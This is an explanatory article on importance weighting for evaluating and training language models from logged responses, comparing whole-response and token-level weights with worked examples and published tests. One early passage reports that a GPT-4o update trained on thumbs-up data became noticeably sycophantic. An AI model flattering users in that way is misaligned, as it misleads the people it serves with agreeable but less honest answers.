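# Token-level versus whole-response importance weighting for language model policies

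## What importance weights do, and two ways to describe a generated response

Importance weighting estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. Each sample's weight is its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Language model researchers use the method to evaluate or train one model using responses from another. A response is a string of tokens (words or parts of words), so a weight can apply to the whole response or to each token separately. These two options have different statistical properties, and common training algorithms differ in which one they use.

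A company that runs a chatbot might have logs of prompts, the chatbot's responses, and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When it has a new model, it may want to estimate how users would have rated that model's responses, or to train the model on the existing ratings. Because human feedback is expensive to collect, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, describe a similar situation, in which models change quickly and the human labels tend to be for an older model's responses.

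Companies already use such ratings to evaluate and train models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a heart emoji. They used it to score candidate models' fresh responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and they also used its score as a reward in training. Importance weighting needs no such classifier because it keeps the original ratings and changes how much each one counts.

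Reweighting also treats the ratings as accurate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. Reweighting would not have helped, because it only corrects for the fact that a different model generated the responses.

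### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far (together, the prefix), and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of the complete response is the product of the token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, with s_t for the prefix that precedes token y_t,

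π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T).

In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The target policy, π, is the model being evaluated or trained. The logging policy, μ, also called the behaviour or rollout policy, is the model that produced the stored responses. It includes the sampling settings, because changing the temperature changes the token probabilities even when the model stays the same.

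A toy example with invented numbers shows the problem with a plain average. A user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and both models can give only three answers. The table omits the end-of-response token because it follows every answer with probability 1.

| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, anytime" | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
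| "Yes, promptly" | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.9 |

Suppose every response gets a rating of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The ratings in the log will average about 0.58, but under the new model they would average 0.74. The best answer makes up a fifth of the log and three fifths of what the new model would write. A larger log would only make the estimate of 0.58 more precise. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) study systems such as search engines and ad placement in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, and they call this kind of data biased and incomplete. It over-represents the outputs the old system favoured and includes no feedback on outputs the system did not show.

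### The importance-weighting identity

The remedy is to weight each stored response by the ratio of its two probabilities:

w(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

Let R(x, y) be the reward, here the rating. For a given prompt, the average reward under the target policy is then

E_π[R] = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) = Σ_y μ(y | x) w(y) R(x, y) = E_μ[w R].

The proof consists of multiplying and dividing by μ(y | x) in the middle step. The left side is the quantity the company wants, and the right side is an average over responses it already has from the old model. Prompts need no correction as long as the new model would face the same ones. Bhargava and colleagues say the operation reweights the logged data as if the evaluated policy had logged them.

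In the toy case the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The weighted average is 0.50 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.74, which is the correct value.

Because each response probability is a product over tokens, the weight is one too. The token ratio compares the two policies at a single step,

ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t),

and the whole-response weight is w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T. For "Yes, promptly" the token ratios are 1.5 and 2, which multiply to 3. For "Yes, anytime" they are 1.5 and one third, which multiply to 0.5. The new model is likelier than the old one to begin with "Yes" and yet only half as likely to give that particular answer, so a token's ratio and the weight of its response can lie on opposite sides of 1.

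The identity holds if μ gives some probability to every response that π could produce. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) gives the exact condition, which is that the sampling distribution must be positive wherever the product of the target probability and the quantity being averaged is not zero. A response that is certain to earn a reward of 0 can therefore be absent from the log without harm. But nobody knows the rewards of unseen responses in advance, so the first condition is the safe one. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the logging policy leaves some outputs unexplored, it is easy to construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

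Ordinary chatbot sampling settings can violate the condition. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach p. If the old model in the toy case had used p = 0.6, "promptly" would never appear after "Yes", because "anytime" alone reaches 0.6. The log would then split evenly between "No" and "Yes, anytime", with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the weighted average would settle at 0.20. The missing 0.54 is the contribution of "Yes, promptly", which the old model could no longer produce. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with responses from outdated copies of a model, avoids the problem by turning off truncation during generation. It also describes the alternative of applying the same truncation to the model in training, so that both policies choose from the same tokens.

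Computing the weights also requires knowing the response's probability under both policies. Swaminathan and Joachims have the logging system record the probability of each output as it produces it. For language models, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the generation software must return the token probabilities it used during generation. The target policy's probabilities can be computed afterward with one pass through the model over the finished response, which is typically much faster than generating it. Xiang and colleagues observe that these likelihoods are often unavailable for models behind an API.

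The assumption that every response gets a rating also fails in real logs. At Meta, about 0.1% of chatbot messages received the heart emoji, and w does not account for which users react. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) adds a separate correction for this, using an estimate of how likely a user is to leave a rating.

### One action or many

So far, we have mostly treated the response as a single object with a single weight. Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to describe it. In the bandit framing (named after slot machines, where a player picks an arm and collects the payout), the model sees a prompt, picks one complete response, and receives a reward. In the token-level decision process, the model picks one token at a time, and each choice changes the context for the next.

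| | Bandit framing | Token-level decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt x | The prefix s_t |
| Action | The complete response y | The next token y_t |
| Transition | None; one action ends the episode | The new token joins the prefix |
| Reward | R(x, y) | 0 at every token before the last, then R(x, y) |
| Ratio for one action | w | ρ_t |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls these the trajectory-wise and token-wise perspectives. Papers switch between them freely. *From r to Q* (2024), for example, uses x and y for the bandit formulation and s and a for the token-level one.

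The transitions in the right-hand column are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given prefix has only one possible result. In a board game or a robotics task, by contrast, the same action can lead to different situations, depending on an opponent or on chance. All the randomness in a response comes from the policy, so a sequence of token choices has the same probability as the response it spells out. The sequence's rewards also add up to R(x, y), so both framings define the same expected reward, as Han and Hu write out formally.

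This equality depends on not discounting rewards. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. When the reward comes at the last token, this would make a long response worth less than a short one with the same rating. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that virtually all implementations set the factor to 1, because the reward scores the response as a whole.

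Some researchers conclude that the token-level description is superfluous. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that, with deterministic transitions and a reward attached only to the end token, generation reduces to a bandit problem and there is no need to model partial responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the decision process used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This conclusion is correct about the objective, but the two descriptions suggest different ways to estimate that objective from another model's responses.

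The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* attributes the difference to the states. Prompts come from a dataset and stay the same when the policy changes, but the policy generates the prefixes, so a new policy will encounter different ones. In the toy case, the old model reaches the prefix "Yes" half the time and the new model three quarters of the time. A token ratio corrects the choice of the next token at that prefix, but not how often the prefix occurs. Correcting for the whole path requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which gives w again. Using token ratios one at a time is therefore an approximation, which treating tokens as actions does not by itself justify. When μ and π are identical, every ratio is 1, so the choice makes no difference.

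### Terminal reward, advantage, bias and variance

A terminal reward, denoted R throughout, is given only once, for the finished response. Examples include a thumbs-up and an automatic check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Training systems often add a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, but the quality score usually still comes at the end.

A terminal reward does not show which tokens deserve the credit. Credit is usually assigned using the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the average alternative at the same point. In the toy case, the old model's expected reward is 0.58 from the prompt and 0.66 once it has written "Yes", so the advantage of "Yes" is 0.08. Continuing with "promptly" raises the expected reward from 0.66 to 0.90, an advantage of 0.24. The complete response "Yes, promptly" has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.58 =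 0.32, which is the sum of the two.

A token's advantage depends on the policy that generates the rest of the response. The new model usually follows "Yes" with "promptly", so its average rating after "Yes" is already 0.82, and the advantage of "promptly" falls from 0.24 to 0.08. The expected rating of the finished response is 0.90 whichever model generated it. One attraction of the bandit framing is that the reward for its single action does not change with the policy. Token values do change, so estimates from the old model's responses can be out of date for the new model.

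Two kinds of error affect any estimate from a log. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many logs of the same size and the true value. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one log to the next. The plain average of the ratings has a bias of −0.16 as an estimate for the new model (0.58 instead of 0.74), while the weighted average has none.

Weighting increases the variance of the average. Suppose a log contains ten responses and each receives exactly its expected rating. On average, two of the ten will be "Yes, promptly", and the weighted average is then 0.74. If there are none, it drops to 0.25. If there are four, it rises to 1.23, which is impossible for a share of thumbs-up ratings. The plain average moves only between 0.50 and 0.66 over the same logs. The weighted average varies this much even though the responses have only two tokens and the largest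 weight is 3. Real responses can have thousands of tokens, with a ratio at each, which is why the choice between w and ρ_t matters so much for variance and why training algorithms differ in which one they use.

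## Estimating a new model's average reward from logged responses

The simplest way to use a log is to multiply each reward by its response's weight and take the average. For n logged prompts x_i with responses y_i, the whole-response estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ_i w(y_i) R(x_i, y_i).

This estimator is unbiased because each term has expectation E_μ[wR], which equals E_π[R] by the importance-weighting identity, and averaging terms with the same expectation leaves that expectation unchanged. Bhargava and colleagues call the method inverse propensity scoring (IPS), a name common in the literature on logged feedback.

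In a smaller example than the frozen rice, every response has exactly two tokens, each either A or B. Regardless of any earlier token, the old model μ picks A with probability 0.5 and the new model π picks A with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for AA and 0 for any other response.

| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Weight w | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 1 |
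| AB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |

The new model's true average reward is 0.64, while the plain average of the log is 0.25. Only AA receives a reward, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, which matches the true average. However, one weighted reward from the log has a variance of 1.23, compared with 0.23 for one reward from a fresh response by the new model. A hundred logged responses therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 19 fresh ones.

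### What a single token ratio estimates

Suppose an analyst uses only the second token's ratio as the weight. AA then gets a weight of 1.6, and the weighted average is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40. A larger log will not fix this, because 0.40 is the right answer to a different question. Multiplying a response's probability under μ by ρ_2 gives

μ(y_1) μ(y_2) × π(y_2) / μ(y_2) = μ(y_1) π(y_2),

which is the response's probability under a mixed policy that takes its first token from the old model and its second from the new one. That policy writes AA with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The first token's ratio gives the opposite mixture and, because the example is symmetric, the same number. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.40 again. In a longer response, a single token ratio gives the value of a policy that follows μ everywhere except at that one token.

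Leaving ratios out does not always bias the estimate. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, drop the ratios of selected states to reduce variance. They show that the resulting bias is the covariance between the product of the dropped ratios and the reward times the remaining ratios. In the example, this covariance is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. If the reward were instead 1 whenever the second token was A, the covariance would be zero, so the second ratio alone would give the correct value of 0.8 and including the first would only add noise.

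Bossens and Thomas look for negligible states by testing the covariance or by checking whether every action in a state has nearly the same estimated value. In text, a choice between two synonyms might pass the second check, but one that determines the final answer would not.

### Per-decision importance sampling

Some ratios can go without any such check. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, start from the intuition that the weight on a reward should not depend on anything that happens after it. Write r_t for the reward that arrives right after token t, and w_t for the prefix weight ρ_1 × … × ρ_t, so that w_T = w. For one response, the two estimators are

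- whole-response: w × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)
- per-decision: w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_T r_T.

(The original paper estimates the value of a given first action and so omits that action's ratio. An estimate that starts from the prompt needs every token's ratio.)

The per-decision estimator is also unbiased, because a token ratio always averages to 1 under the old model. At any prefix s,

Σ_a μ(a | s) × π(a | s) / μ(a | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) = 1.

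The first t tokens are already in place when r_t arrives. Whatever those tokens are, the product of the later ratios averages to 1, so E_μ[w r_t] = E_μ[w_t r_t]. This argument does not allow dropping the earlier ratios, because they correct for how often the new model would have reached the prefix, and r_t may depend on that prefix. This is why the estimate of 0.40 was wrong.

Precup and colleagues tested their methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems with two actions in each state. The policies resemble those in the example, with the target policy choosing the first action 80% of the time and one of the two logging policies choosing evenly. The new algorithms improved on methods that weight whole episodes, but these problems gave a random reward at every step, which is what per-decision weighting exploits.

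### With a terminal reward the two estimators are identical

When the reward is terminal, r_1 to r_{T−1} are all 0 and r_T = R, so every term of the per-decision sum disappears except the last:

w_1 × 0 + w_2 × 0 + … + w_T × R = wR.

When the only reward comes at the end of the response, the per-decision estimate equals the whole-response estimate. Per-decision weighting drops the ratios of tokens that come after a reward, and no tokens come after a terminal reward. The two estimates therefore agree on every response and have the same expectation and variance. In the example, both assign 2.56 to AA and 0 to the other three responses.

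Describing generation as a sequence of token decisions therefore does not, by itself, avoid the product of all the ratios. Software may store the reward as a list of a thousand numbers, 999 of them zeros, but the nonzero one must still be multiplied by the full weight. An estimator that replaces w with something smaller is either biased or uses extra information. Han and Hu make a related point about training, where whole-response and token-level weights each give unbiased gradient estimates, but for different objectives.

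### When some of the reward arrives earlier

Per-decision weights can help when some of the reward arrives before the last token. Common cases are a penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, a user rating after each turn of a conversation, and a score for each step of a mathematical solution. With a rating per turn, the weight for the first rating uses only the token ratios from the first reply, and the weight for the second uses those from both replies. The user's messages contribute no ratios as long as the user would respond in the same way to the same conversation with either model.

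The gain is visible in a version of the example where each A earns 1 as soon as the model writes it. AA then earns 2 in total, AB and BA each earn 1, and BB earns 0. The new model's true average is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

| Response | Total reward | Whole-response estimate | Per-decision estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 2.56 × 2 = 5.12 | 1.6 + 2.56 = 4.16 |
| AB | 1 | 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 | 1.6 + 0 = 1.60 |
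| BA | 1 | 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Variance | | 4.20 | 2.51 |

Both estimators average 1.6, but the per-decision one has 40% less variance. Part of the reduction comes from the first weighted reward, whose variance falls from 1.10 to 0.64 because it is no longer multiplied by the second token's ratio. The rest comes from the covariance between the two weighted rewards, which falls from 1.00 to 0.38 and counts twice in the total variance. The second weighted reward's variance stays at 1.10 because that reward comes at the end of the response.

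The drift penalty typically subtracts β × ln(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) from the reward at each token, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. It is usually called a KL penalty because the average of this logarithm under π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the reference. Each token's penalty depends only on the tokens up to and including that one, so per-decision weighting treats it as an early reward and gives it weight w_t, while the final score keeps weight w.

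In the original example, only AA earns a reward of 1. If we add a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and the old model as the reference, the new model's average reward after penalties is 0.60. Per-decision weights reduce the variance by about 35% for the penalties alone, but increase it slightly, from 0.98 to 1.04, for the score and penalties together. This is because AA has both the largest weight and the largest penalty, and whole-response weighting multiplies the entire penalty by the full weight. It therefore subtracts slightly more from the most extreme value in the log, which is 2.32 with whole-response weighting and 2.36 with per-decision weights. So an early reward does not guarantee that per-decision weights will reduce the variance.

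### When per-decision weighting increases variance

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows that multiplying fewer ratios does not always reduce variance. It gives three examples, each with two steps, deterministic transitions and a logging policy that chooses actions uniformly. The whole-trajectory estimator has lower variance than the per-decision estimator in two of them (0.12 against 0.2448, and 0.2304 against 0.2688) and higher variance in the third (0.5424 against 0.4528).

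The weight w_t is the average of w over everything that could happen after token t. Replacing w with this conditional average can never increase the variance of a single weighted reward. But the estimator adds up several weighted rewards, and the variance of the sum also depends on the covariances between them, which the replacement can increase or decrease.

A variant of the two-token example shows an extreme case of this effect. A first A earns a reward of 1, and a second A after it earns −1. Only AB has a nonzero total reward, and the new model writes it 16% of the time. Whole-response weighting adds up the rewards before applying the weight, so AA contributes 2.56 × (1 − 1) = 0 and AB contributes 0.64. Per-decision weighting gives AA's two rewards different weights, so they no longer cancel. AA contributes 1.6 − 2.56 = −0.96 and AB contributes 1.6. Both estimators still average 0.16,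 but the variance is 0.08 with whole-response weighting and 0.84 with per-decision weighting.

Liu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for per-decision weighting to have no more variance than whole-trajectory weighting when rewards are between 0 and 1. Take the weight of the trajectory up to some step, and multiply it by a reward received at or before that step. The condition is that the weight and this product are positively correlated for every such pair of steps. They expect it to hold when the new policy tends to favour the trajectories that earn more, for example because it is close to optimal. The version of the example that rewards every A meets the condition. A KL penalty measured against the logging policy makes the condition harder to meet, because the tokens with the highest ratios also incur the largest penalties.

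A third estimator avoids products over time. It weights each reward by how much more often the new policy visits the current state and takes the current action than the logging policy does. This helps a great deal in many control problems, because different histories can lead to the same state and the weight averages over them. It doesn't help with text, because the state is the whole prefix and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The ratio of visiting probabilities is therefore w_t again, the product of the token probability ratios up to step t.

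### Adding a prediction of the reward

Another way to reduce variance is to predict the reward and use the log only to correct the prediction. Let R̂(x, y) be a reward model's prediction for a finished response. The doubly robust estimator for a single action is

V̂_DR = average over the log of [ E_π[R̂(x, ·)] + w × (R − R̂) ].

The first term is the reward model's average prediction for responses by the new model. The second uses the logged rewards to correct that prediction. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the reward model is correct, which explains its name. Bhargava and colleagues prove this for their version. Variance falls because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards. In the two-token example, even a poor reward model that predicts 0.25 for every response, the unweighted average of the logged rewards, reduces the variance from 1.23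 to 0.78 and leaves the estimate unbiased.

Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended the idea to sequences of decisions in 2016. Their estimator needs a prediction at every step. Let Q̂(s_t, y_t) be the predicted future reward if token y_t follows prefix s_t and the new model writes the rest, and let V̂(s_t) be the average of Q̂ over the new model's next-token probabilities. The estimate for one response is

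V̂(s_1) + Σ_t w_t × [ r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, y_t) ],

with V̂ equal to 0 after the last token. Each bracket compares what the model predicted just before a step with what it predicts just after. Rearranging the sum shows why the estimate is unbiased when the weights are correct:

Σ_t w_t r_t + Σ_t w_{t−1} × [ V̂(s_t) − ρ_t Q̂(s_t, y_t) ],

where w_0 = 1. The first part is the per-decision estimator. In the second, each bracket averages to zero under the old model, however bad the predictions are, provided that they do not depend on the response being evaluated. Good predictions make the second part cancel much of the noise in the first.

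In this form, the token-level description is useful when the reward is terminal. In the original example, half of the logged responses that begin with A earn the reward and none that begin with B do. Suppose an analyst uses these rates as the first-token values, so Q̂ = 0.5 for a first A and 0 for a first B. These values are out of date because they assume the old model writes the second token. Used alone, they give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the same wrong answer as a single token ratio. Suppose also that the second-token predictions are correct, so V̂ after a first A is 0.8. The estimate is then 0.40 + 1.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.88 for any response that begins with A and 0.40 for any that begins with B. These average to exactly 0.64, with a variance of 0.06 instead of 1.23. Only the first ratio multiplies the correction for the outdated first-token value, while the full weight w multiplies the error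 in the last prediction, which is zero here.

A perfect reward model for finished responses would also bring the variance close to zero, but the single-action version needs E_π[R̂], which in practice means generating new responses and scoring them. The stepwise version needs no new responses, but it needs a prediction for every possible next token at every logged prefix, because V̂ has to be the new model's average of Q̂. Taking V̂ and Q̂ from separate networks breaks this relationship, so the bracketed terms no longer average to zero and the estimate can be biased even with perfect weights.

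### Tests on real text

Bhargava and colleagues took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from popular models and a preference ranking. They treated Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3, up to pure Llama3. Each policy produces a ranked list of K responses rather than a single response, and it earns a reward if the human's favourite is at the top. They compared importance weights for the ordered list with importance weights for the unordered set.

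Weighting ordered lists gave the largest errors for every K. Weighting sets gave the smallest for K above 2, followed by the doubly robust estimators. The human's choice depends on which responses are in the list and not on their order, so a set's weight averages out differences between orderings that don't affect the reward. When K = 7, the set always contains all seven candidates, so its weight is exactly 1. For K = 2, a reward model alone did well, mainly because most of the true values were close to 0.5. The test is easier than a real log in one important respect, because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the seven candidates, whereas a chatbot chooses among an enormous number of possible responses.

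*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested whole-response weights on open-ended generation. The prompts were 4,961 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5's scores served as ground truth, and GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, was the everyday judge.

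They computed the weights w by passing the logged responses back through each model and adding up the log-probabilities. A common check on these weights is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. It was 0.6% of the log for the modified prompt, 0.7% for the larger model and 0.4% for the unhelpful one. At 0.6%, a log of about 5,000 responses has an effective sample size of about 30.

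The next measure was how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly, averaged over different log sizes and numbers of ground-truth labels.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Whole-response weights, divided by their sum | 38% |
| Whole-response weights, smoothed using the judge's scores | 47% |
| Doubly robust, unsmoothed weights | 78% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights and an adjustment for length | 94% |
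| Fresh responses and a calibrated judge, no weights | 94% |

Guessing would get 50%. The smoothed weights appeared reliable, with effective sample sizes between 82% and 99%. Their typical error was also small, at 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.022 of a basic version of the fresh-response method. But nearly equal weights leave an estimate close to the log's own average, which is probably why the estimates did not distinguish the policies. The strong doubly robust results don't show that the weights work either, because Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the estimator relied almost entirely on its reward predictions, which used fresh responses.

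It is unclear how much of this failure is due to whole-response weighting itself. The effective sample size for the copy of the logging model was only 26%, when it should have been 100% with every weight exactly 1. The recomputed probabilities evidently differed from those used during generation, and the researchers suspect tokenization mismatches and numerical differences in the hosting service. The log also contained few responses like those the other policies typically write, which would limit precision even with perfect probabilities. The researchers say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes.

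Xiang and colleagues estimated whole-response ratios without token probabilities, by training a classifier to estimate how much likelier a response was to come from the new model than from the old one. They used these ratios to estimate the new model's win rate against a pool of opponents. With GPT-4 as the new model, weighting alone missed the true win rate by 0.414 on average, and the doubly robust estimator missed it by 0.088. But a method that applied the same kind of correction with every weight set to 1 did just as well, with an error of 0.086. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three errors were 0.272, 0.065 and 0.075. So nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions rather than the ratios. As their analysis shows, when most ratios are close to zero, the correction term is also close to zero, and the doubly robust estimate depends almost entirely on the predictions. Their own method,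 which matches old and new responses by similarity of meaning, reduced the errors to 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are evidence against using estimated ratios on black-box models, but weaker evidence against using exact ones.

A fourth test involved far fewer possible actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* analysed 280 rated turns from seven people. The action at each turn was a choice of tool and a choice between a concise and a detailed style, and the weight was the product of the ratios for those two choices. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. The estimates suggested that always using a tool would give the highest average reward, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one, although the 95% intervals overlapped. They also suggested that constant tool use would make users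 with low health literacy and high confidence less satisfied.

Users in this study rated about 80% of the turns individually, so the researchers could have used per-decision weights. They instead treated each turn as a separate decision, and they do not claim that their estimate is unbiased for whole conversations. A policy that uses more tools early in a conversation would change the context for its later choices, and the weights do not account for this. The first three tests had only one reward per response or list, so they could not have distinguished per-decision from whole-response weights. None of the four tests used a learned value for each prefix, though Landesberg and Narayan list a stepwise doubly robust estimator as future work.

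It is often easier to evaluate a new language model by having it answer the same prompts and grading its responses with an automated judge. Textbook off-policy evaluation assumes that running the new policy is impossible or dangerous, as with an untested medical treatment, but a company can usually run a new language model. Generating responses is cheap and good grading is expensive, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, so the company can spend its effort on making the judge reliable. They recommend checking the judge against 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy. In their own test, this check showed that the judge overrated the unhelpful model by 0.31. Importance weighting remains useful when the reward exists only in the log, as with the reactions of real users, and when the number of possible actions is small or the new model is very close to the old one.

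## Limiting the variance of whole-response weights

The longer the responses, the closer the new model must be to the old one. Differences too small to notice at any single token can compound over thousands of tokens and make a whole-response weight useless.

### How the variance grows with length

At a given prefix, the chi-squared divergence δ between the two models is the variance of the token ratio under the old model. Since the ratio averages 1, the average of its square is 1 + δ. Suppose that every token has the same δ and that the ratios are independent. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

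E_μ[w²] = E_μ[ρ_1²] × … × E_μ[ρ_T²] = (1 + δ)^T,

and the variance of w is (1 + δ)^T − 1. In the two-token example, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4 with equal probability, which gives δ = 0.36 and E_μ[w²] = 1.36² = 1.85. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove the version in which δ differs from one position to the next.

The formula also holds when the ratios depend on earlier tokens, if δ is the same at every prefix. This can be shown by averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on. If δ is only the largest divergence at any prefix, (1 + δ)^T is an upper bound, and Li and Liu (2025) state the growth of the variance in this form.

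A δ of 0.001 is very small. If the old model gave two tokens equal probability, the new one would give them probabilities of about 51.6% and 48.4%. The second moment E_μ[w²] is then about 1.1 for a response of 100 tokens, 2.7 for 1,000 and 22,000 for 10,000. Its reciprocal is roughly the effective sample size as a share of the logged responses, which falls from 90% to 37% to one in 22,000.

The average weight is still exactly 1 at every length, but the typical weight shrinks as responses get longer. In the two-token choice just described, the ratios are about 1.032 and 0.968. A typical response contains equal numbers of tokens with each ratio, and each pair multiplies the weight by 1.032 × 0.968 = 0.999. A response of 10,000 tokens has 5,000 pairs, so its typical weight is 0.999^5,000, or about e^−5 = 0.007.

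A few responses with very large weights keep the average at 1. The logarithm of w is a sum of many small terms, so it is approximately normal, with mean −Tδ/2 and variance Tδ. At 10,000 tokens, half of the total weight comes from the one response in about 1,300 whose weight exceeds 148. A sample of 1,000 logged responses has a 46% chance of containing none of these. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the standard error calculated from the same sample will be too small because the responses that cause the variance are missing.

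These numbers are realistic for training. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded the weights of 217,454 responses over a training run in which the model was never more than a few updates ahead of the copy that had generated them. The standard deviation of ln w was about 0.0304 × √T. The square of 0.0304 is about 0.0009, close to the δ used here. Zhang and colleagues found the same square-root growth in a different model.

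### What each altered weight estimates

Most remedies replace w with some function φ(w) that varies less. The average over the log then becomes

E_μ[φ(w) R] = Σ_y μ(y | x) φ(w(y)) R(x, y).

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that any such function implicitly replaces the new model with a distribution proportional to μ × φ(w). This shows what each remedy estimates. The table applies several remedies to the two-token example, in which only AA earns a reward and the correct answer is 0.64.

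| Weight | Weight of AA | Average estimate | Bias | Variance of one weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, w | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Product capped at 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.75 |
| Each token ratio capped at 1.4 | 1.96 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Responses with w above 2 discarded | 0 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, w^(1/T) | 1.6 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| No weight | 1 | 0.25 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

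**Capping the product.** Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, replaced each weight with min(w, c). The estimate then converges to Σ_y min(π, cμ) R, in which no response counts for more than c times its probability under the old model. The bias is

−Σ (π − cμ) R, summed over the responses with w > c.

With the weights capped at c, the variance is at most c × E_π[R²] / n, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed c/n, however long the responses are. Without the cap, the variance would grow with response length, but the cap introduces a bias that grows with length instead.

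Ionides recommends a cap that grows as √n, where n is the number of logged responses, so that both the bias and the variance vanish as n grows. With 5,000 logged responses, the cap is about 71. This cap would never apply in the two-token example, where the largest weight is 2.56. But for responses of 10,000 tokens with δ = 0.001, the normal approximation implies that the capped weights average only about 0.53, so if every response earned a reward of 1, the estimate would be about 0.53 instead of 1.

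Ionides also gives a method that estimates the squared error at each possible cap from the data and chooses the cap with the smallest estimate. It worked about as well as the √n rule in his examples. However, it estimates the bias from the weights that the cap reduces, so it has little data for that estimate when the responses with the largest weights are missing from the log.

The bias also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example, so that AA earns 0 and every other response earns −1, should make no substantive difference. But the capped weight now multiplies a reward of 0, so the estimate is −0.36, which is correct. Dividing by the average weight removes this dependence but adds some bias in small samples. In the original example, the average capped weight is 0.86, and dividing by it raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.58.

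**Capping each token ratio before multiplying** gives the weight min(ρ_1, c) × … × min(ρ_T, c), and the estimate converges to the same kind of sum, with the minimum applied to each token ratio. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of an open-source training library, includes this product in several combined estimators. In the example, this method looks almost the same as capping the product, but it also lowers the weights of AB and BA from 0.64 to 0.56, although neither was large.

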